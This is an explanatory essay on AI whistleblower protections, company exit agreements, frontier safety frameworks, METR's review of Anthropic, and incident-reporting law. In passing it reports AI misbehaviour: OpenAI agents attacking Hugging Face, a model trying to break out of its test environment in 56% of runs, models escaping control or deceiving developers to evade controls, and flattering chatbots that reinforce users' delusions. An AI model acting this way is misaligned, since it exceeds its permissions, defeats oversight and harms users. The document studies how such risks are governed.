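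The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

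This definition would exclude most of the chatbot dangers that OpenAI's staff noticed in 2025. A flattering model harms people in separate conversations. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had fewer than 50 victims, and a person carried it out. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to what the legislature meant to cover, but an employee who foresaw it would have needed reason to expect enormous damage.

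LawAI explains that any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. This right may be more useful than the right to report a danger, because an employee can compare what the company promised with what it did, without estimating how many people might die.

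SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the company, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to them.

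SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

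Even a successful report may not lead to action. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Outside organisations that test models get no protection. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that these evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't share the companies' conflicts of interest.

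### The federal bill and European law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay if the company retaliated. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court.

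By June 2026 the bill was still in the committee it had been referred to on the day Grassley introduced it. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, though they think both versions leave significant gaps.

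From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects current staff, former employees and contractors, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public faces imminent danger. But the employee has to report a breach of EU law, so the directive may not protect someone who reports a danger that the Act permits. It may also offer little protection to someone at a laboratory's headquarters in San Francisco, where California law governs her employment.

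### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. This is much harsher than withholding severance pay, which companies don't usually owe. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so they could not explain why they were silent.

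Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. The journalist Kelsey Piper then revealed the terms in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, although Vox found his signature on company documents that contained similar powers. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it shows that documents giving the company power to take back equity had reached its chief executive.

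Within days, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual. Ordinary confidentiality duties remained. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and seek permission before talking to regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports in this way. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

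### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments.

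The letter first asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to employees' equity, to prevent criticism about risks. OpenAI had largely conceded this by the time the letter appeared. Anthropic, which had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use them in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

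The second request was for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline, and SB 53 later required large developers to have an internal channel. These channels don't send reports to an independent organisation, which could have judged from outside the company whether a warning was serious.

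The third request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Former OpenAI employees now criticise the company openly, but current employees have much more to lose, and a promise about culture is hard to check. The fourth request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No leading laboratory is known to have made that promise. Any company would find it hard to accept because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed. An independent organisation could make those judgements instead, so the fourth request would be more reasonable if companies granted the second in full.

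### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A non-disparagement clause can restrict someone long after the information is public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, left in 2017 with a severance agreement that contained such a clause. The agreement also sent disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. She says Facebook fired her before she could submit evidence of sexual harassment by executives. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and that an investigation found her allegations "misleading and unfounded", NZ Herald reported.

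She complained to the SEC in April 2024, then published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. According to her lawyers' filing, Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Meta warned her publisher five days before publication that the book might be defamatory, and the next day began an arbitration based on the clause. This was much easier for Meta than a defamation claim, because defamation requires a false statement, while the agreement prohibited "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" whether or not they were true.

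Wynn-Williams did not attend the emergency hearing. She says Meta sent notice to an email address she had not used for years. The arbitrator found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without urgent relief, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and ordered her to stop promoting the book or criticising the company. The order could not stop her publisher, which had never signed the agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

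The arbitrator later suggested that even informal talks with legislators could breach the order, because they might repeat her allegations. She still testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. In 2026 a second arbitrator indicated that she would also breach it by choosing to appear at an event if she should know that the book was on sale there and that her presence would probably increase sales. She sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. Meta then sought further sanctions, citing reports that the publicity had increased sales.

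Meta is seeking $50,000 from its former employee for each breach of the agreement. Sixteen breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 Meta paid her when she left. Meta's best argument also rests on that payment. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that the company told a federal judge in August 2026 that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the money. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta called her memoir "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims".

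People can reasonably accept money to keep quiet about an ordinary workplace quarrel, but when the subject is a danger to users, the people who most need the information have no say in the agreement. Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable alternative to signing, and that Meta told shareholders in 2022 that it didn't enforce such clauses against people discussing unlawful conduct at work. Her lawyers argue that the order violates the First Amendment, and that a 2022 law lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid forced arbitration.

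In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board restricted severance agreements that require workers to give up rights such as the freedom to criticise their employer. The ruling is of limited use to whistleblowers because US labour law excludes most managers, who are often the people with access to important findings.

The order was still in force when Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, and she had to avoid speaking directly about her own experience at Facebook. Meta had failed to suppress the book, but a current employee following the case would learn that speaking out can mean years of legal trouble.

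### Why companies object to leaks

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A leaked safety test might show how to make a model help with a weapon, and leaked research can reveal a product plan to competitors. Secrecy also protects users, since OpenAI's reviewers read conversations about suicide and violence that the people who wrote them did not agree to make public.

Leaks are also selective, and they can make a company more secretive with its own staff, as Instagram became after Haugen's disclosures.

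Most of these objections are weaker when an employee goes to a regulator. The regulator can keep users' conversations and trade secrets confidential, and it can demand documents the employee left out. A company that wants fewer leaks to the press therefore has a reason to support a regulator that employees trust to act.

### What disclosures have achieved

Whistleblowers have been better at getting attention than at changing the law. Haugen's documents led to Senate hearings within weeks, and Wynn-Williams's allegations prompted several Senate inquiries. Chuck Grassley's office cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for his bill. The revelations about OpenAI therefore clearly influenced the bill, but it has yet to protect anyone.

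Disclosures have had more effect in court. Arturo Béjar was a key witness in trials against Meta in New Mexico, Los Angeles and Tennessee, according to MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026). Before the states' trial in Oakland, Meta accused him of destroying evidence by exchanging disappearing messages with state attorneys general on Signal. The judge refused to bar him and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. Whistleblowers can thus face scrutiny of their own conduct years after leaving, and would be wise to keep their messages.

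Lawsuits can also elicit testimony from people who would never approach a journalist. In December 2025 a judge refused to stop a former Meta researcher from disclosing, at a deposition, information the company considered privileged, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*. Testimony varies in value, however. A whistleblower's statement to the Oakland jury that "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids", reported in Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*, is only an opinion.

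The effect on products is the hardest to establish, because a company under pressure from leaks is usually also facing lawsuits and new laws. Companies seem to act faster when a change costs less. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days, and Meta corrected its chatbot rules almost as quickly once Reuters asked about them, but neither change threatened much revenue. Hiding like counts did threaten substantial revenue, and Meta agreed to do it for all teenagers only in the August 2026 settlement, almost five years after Haugen testified.

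## Rules that tie a finding to a decision

When an employee takes a warning to a regulator or a reporter, it is usually because nobody inside the company had to act on it. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance what it will do about a particular finding, and a law can force it to do so. Such a rule has to specify what triggers it, who decides whether that has happened, what the company must then do, who can waive that requirement, and who outside the company finds out.

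### What the laboratories have promised

The main rules of this kind at AI laboratories are frontier safety frameworks. These published policies specify which safeguards a test result requires before a company trains a model further, uses it or releases it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, starts with automated tests of what a model can do, with "indicative thresholds" for the scores that OpenAI sets beforehand. Staff report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, such as someone building a biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

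The advisory group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on published argument. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

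Google DeepMind's framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, lists "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A model reaches High or Critical | A report falls due, or a model crosses a capability threshold | A test raises the alarm for a critical level |
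| Who judges | The advisory group, then the chief executive or his delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| What must follow | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A published case that the benefits justify the risks | A response plan, and a safety case before wide release |
| Who can waive it | The chief executive or his delegate, unless the board reverses him | The same two people, but the board and the trust must approve some cases | The same councils |
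| Who outside learns of it | The public, from summaries that OpenAI may redact | The public, from redacted reports, and sometimes an outside reviewer | The public, from model reports, and governments in some serious cases |

All three companies let insiders make the final decision. The frameworks also cover only catastrophes, so most of what OpenAI's staff found about ChatGPT in 2025 would not have triggered one. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Emotional dependence develops over months, and a company can withdraw a flattering model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework because it did not fit the criteria.

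### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI applied tighter controls while it was still unsure, and by 1 September it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

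OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also held back a large training run until 28 August. These delays are the best public evidence that a framework can change what a laboratory does, although the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave the company a second reason to slow down.

The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk was much weaker than the trigger, because the framework sets no number for it. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards as a whole to be sufficient, but nobody outside the company can check that judgement against a standard set beforehand. The results also depended on the test. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra never tried to break into the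 surrounding systems, while Sol tried in 56 percent of runs, but in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations the comparison favoured Sol.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI was still saying it would make the update. In late September it was still writing a separate framework for documenting safety during training.

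One of the August changes is better designed than anything in the framework itself. When automated monitoring of a training run flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The run should therefore stop by default, even if nobody argues for a pause or answers the page. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, about 20 percent as much as the work it monitors.

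A rule also needs people to apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the company's 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment included a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise.

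Anthropic's reason was that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it also wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable.

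The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, an employee might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to keep it. The best defence of the company is that it would probably have broken the promise under pressure, so the new policy is a more honest description of what it will do.

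Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can largely automate AI research, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it has fallen behind them. Anthropic says it is preparing for a tight race in which at least one competitor is careless, but in that case it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's remaining duty in that case is to explain its decision. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report, which must also describe what the company did to warn the public and seek regulation. This makes it hard to shelve a finding without making a decision, but easier than before to reject one with reasons. OpenAI has a similar exception that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable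 ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### What METR found at Anthropic

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, or if it expects them to. The speedup must also plausibly result from automation and be likely to cause further acceleration. Anthropic changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July, saying it had proved hard to put into practice.

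In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, putting the central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and calling a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated from figures in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

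The public wording is literally consistent with 1.97, but most readers would imagine a lower number. The private report also said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly supports Anthropic's wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

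A precise threshold achieves little when the measurement is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's main index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a threshold of 2, this evidence supports either answer, so the result depends on what the company does when it is unsure. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical because it couldn't rule that out, whereas Anthropic, in its public report, treated a number just under the threshold as under it.

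On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously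 fast, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead. METR was allowed to tell readers that the redactions existed and roughly what they covered. Otherwise, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the important evidence.

The policy requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust must approve the reviewers and can also request a review, which gives someone other than the chief executive a way to start one.

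OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a similar arrangement, a pilot in which METR and three other organisations work inside the company under agreed procedures for settling disputes and publishing results.

### What California and the EU require

Laboratories can rewrite their voluntary promises, but California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, makes part of them binding. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

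A company must tell that office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers deaths or injuries from a model escaping control or from tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, even if no one has been hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A study showing that a chatbot worsens users' delusions would not qualify.

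Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, which California's law does not authorize the state to do.

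The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies. The code sets these deadlines for a first report after a company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
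| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company could therefore have to report a single suicide in Europe if a model contributed to it, whereas California's law mainly covers disasters. But an incident report comes after the harm. To make companies act on a finding earlier, the code requires them to send the EU's AI Office a safety report around the time of release, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. A template by METR (2025), based mainly on the code, includes a section on how the company makes that decision.

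OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both laws, says that OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reason and the foreseeable conditions under which that reason would no longer hold. A later reader can use those conditions to judge when to reopen the decision.

OpenAI keeps its document on legal requirements separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic does the same with its own documents. California's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks presumably applies to the legal document. A company could therefore put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document and remain free to abandon them, provided it doesn't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Both laws are also too new for anyone to tell whether they change companies' decisions.

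### What older industries have learned

Drug makers have had a duty to report side effects for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. The duty applies even if the manufacturer doesn't believe the drug was responsible, and a report is not an admission that it was. Under a similar rule, Meta would have had to send Project Mercury's result to a regulator even if it called the method flawed.

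A reporting duty gets a finding to someone with authority, who may still take years to decide. Companies mostly comply with the duty. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) found that manufacturers missed the deadline for about 10 percent of 1.6 million reports. Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied 462 drugs that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects, and found that individual case reports formed part of the evidence for 71 percent. But the median delay between the first report of the side effect and the first withdrawal was six years.

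Makers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. They can spend up to ten working days investigating first. The phrase "reasonably supports" lets a company say it was still investigating.

In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report that the Gree dehumidifiers their company sold could overheat and catch fire. Prosecutors said the two had known about the defect for at least six months before the companies reported it. It was the first time US prosecutors had taken individuals to trial for this offence, about half a century after Congress created the duty to report. The case shows that executives can be convicted for withholding a finding, but such rare prosecutions may not deter many of them.

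Clinical trials offer the best evidence for setting the terms of a study in advance. US law requires researchers to register most drug trials in a public database and state the main outcome they plan to measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before the database opened in 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer choose a main outcome after seeing which results had come out well. Better standard care, which leaves less room for a new drug to help, might also explain part of the drop.

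Researchers in the same system often miss a deadline when nobody enforces it. They generally have a year after a trial ends to post its results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41 percent of 4,209 trials had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. The FDA could have fined the sponsors thousands of dollars a day, but it had fined no one by then.

In aviation, the rules mostly encourage people to report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Someone who reports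 a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the act was deliberate or criminal or caused an accident. NASA removes names before sharing the reports.

Aviation staff file around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that limited immunity gets people to describe mistakes they could have hidden. The number of crashes this has prevented is much harder to show, because aircraft and training have improved over the same period. Immunity suits an engineer who admits that she skipped a test better than a company that ignored the result. It would work poorly for executives at Meta or OpenAI because a company may earn money every day from a harmful feature it leaves in place, whereas a pilot gains nothing from misreading a chart.

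### The auditor and the research foundation in Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states created two new ways for outsiders to learn what the company knows. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must both approve. The auditor can question staff and examine raw data, internal documents and communications to check whether Meta is carrying out the terms.

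If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor can take concerns straight to the states, but its recommendations are otherwise "non-binding". This is still an improvement on most arrangements at AI laboratories, because an outsider decides whether there is a material weakness. But the states would have to go to court if they thought Meta's plan was inadequate.

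The public may see little of the audits, because the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit. Arturo Béjar wants "effectiveness obligations", which would judge Meta by how much harm teenagers experience, as measured by someone other than Meta, rather than by whether it complies with specific requirements. If Meta turned on the two-hour daily limit for every teenage account and half of the teenagers got round it by lying about their age, it might have complied with the limit but achieved only half the expected benefit. The settlement does set accuracy standards for checking ages, so an auditor could catch this particular failure.

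According to Bracy, in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*, the auditor will work for five years. The settlement also sets up an independent foundation for research on social media, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. This research could answer questions that Meta has a reason to avoid. But the teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. For example, a girl whom strangers are harassing might not want researchers to see her account. The announced terms don't oblige Meta to respond to the foundation's findings.

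A separate term may do more to connect Meta's research with its public statements. The California Attorney General's Office reports that a court order will forbid the company from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features. If staff find that hardly anyone uses a tool, executives who then praise it in public risk breaching the order, though they could still comply by saying nothing about it.

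### A procedure for an AI safety team

A single company can combine the stronger parts of these rules. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory wants to release a new chatbot, but its safety team worries that the model will start to confirm users' delusions in very long conversations.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold before testing | On 2 March the team records that the launch will wait if the model confirms a delusion in more than 2% of 1,000 long test conversations | Evidence from clinical trials |
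| Named decider | The same document names the company's president, and a deputy if she is away | Reasoned proposal, with indirect support from experiments on groups |
| Deadline | The model fails in 34 conversations, or 3.4%. The president has five working days, and the launch stays blocked until she answers | Evidence that firms usually meet enforced deadlines; the block is a reasoned proposal |
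| Written reason for refusal | She allows the launch, because the current model fails in 5.1% of the same conversations, and promises to get below 2% by 1 June | Reasoned proposal, with a precedent in transport |
| Copy to the board | The safety team sends the directors its original result and her reason the same day | Reasoned proposal |
| Later check | On 1 June a different team repeats the test and gets 3.1%, so the president has to decide again | Evidence from health care |

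The president's decision is defensible, since blocking the launch would have left people with a worse chatbot. The procedure guarantees that somebody makes a decision, gives a reason that others can check and is told if the reason turns out to be wrong, though the decision may still be a bad one.

The easiest way to evade the threshold is to set it so high that no model will fail. To prevent this, the directors or an outside evaluator could approve the threshold. A less obvious way is to repeat the test until the model passes. A model that confirms delusions in 2.5 percent of conversations should fail, but it would pass a single test of 1,000 conversations about 18 percent of the time by luck. In five independent tests, it would have about a 63 percent chance of passing at least once. The team therefore has to register every run before it starts, as researchers register trials, and report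 all of them.

Naming one decider addresses the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané observed, although nobody has tested whether it makes AI companies safer. An executive can evade the rule by delegating the decision to a junior manager who won't dare to delay a launch. The decider should therefore be senior enough to accept the commercial loss, but someone that senior probably also answers for revenue. The copy to the board partly reduces this conflict.

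Companies usually evade a deadline by arguing about when it began. A manager can call a result preliminary for months, much as a manufacturer can say it is still investigating a defect. The five days should therefore start when any registered test first crosses the threshold, even if the team doubts the method. The president can give those doubts as her reason. Managers might also avoid the block by calling the launch a limited experiment, so the block should cover any public release, however small.

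The closest precedent for requiring a written reason for not acting is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents but can't order anyone to act. When the board sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the law requires the department to reply within 90 days and give detailed reasons if it refuses. The board says recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Most recipients are outside the department and aren't bound by this rule, so the figure doesn't show that requiring written reasons increases adoption.

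An executive who must explain in writing why she declined to act can satisfy the rule with an empty sentence such as "we weighed the risks and benefits". Requiring her to state what evidence would change her mind, as OpenAI's legal framework roughly does, makes that harder. Company lawyers will object that a written refusal would help plaintiffs. They have a point, because heavy penalties for knowing about a harm can discourage firms from testing for it. But a jury may look more favorably on a specific, honest reason than on an unanswered warning.

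Directors have a legal reason to read what they receive. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety after two crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. But managers can bury a finding deep in the papers for a board meeting, or send a summary that lawyers have softened, so the safety team sends the original result directly to the directors, rather than the president's office doing so. Directors who own a lot of stock may still side with the president.

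The later check has the second-strongest evidence, after the threshold. Ivers and colleagues (2012) reviewed 140 randomised studies that measured health workers' performance and told them the results. Compliance with good practice typically rose by only about 4 percentage points, but some groups improved much more. A company can evade the check by replacing the test or reorganising the team before June. Specifying the test and the date in the original document helps prevent this, as does assigning the check to an outside evaluator whom the company can't reassign.

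A laboratory could not send every finding through all six steps. If its researchers produced 2,000 a year, the president would decide about eight every working day, and would soon approve them without reading them. The laboratory would have to reserve the full procedure for serious dangers and let lower-ranking managers decide the rest. Whoever sorts the findings could then keep an awkward one from the president by calling it minor. To catch this, someone outside the product teams could reread a random sample of the findings labeled minor each quarter and send the board any that should have gone to the president.
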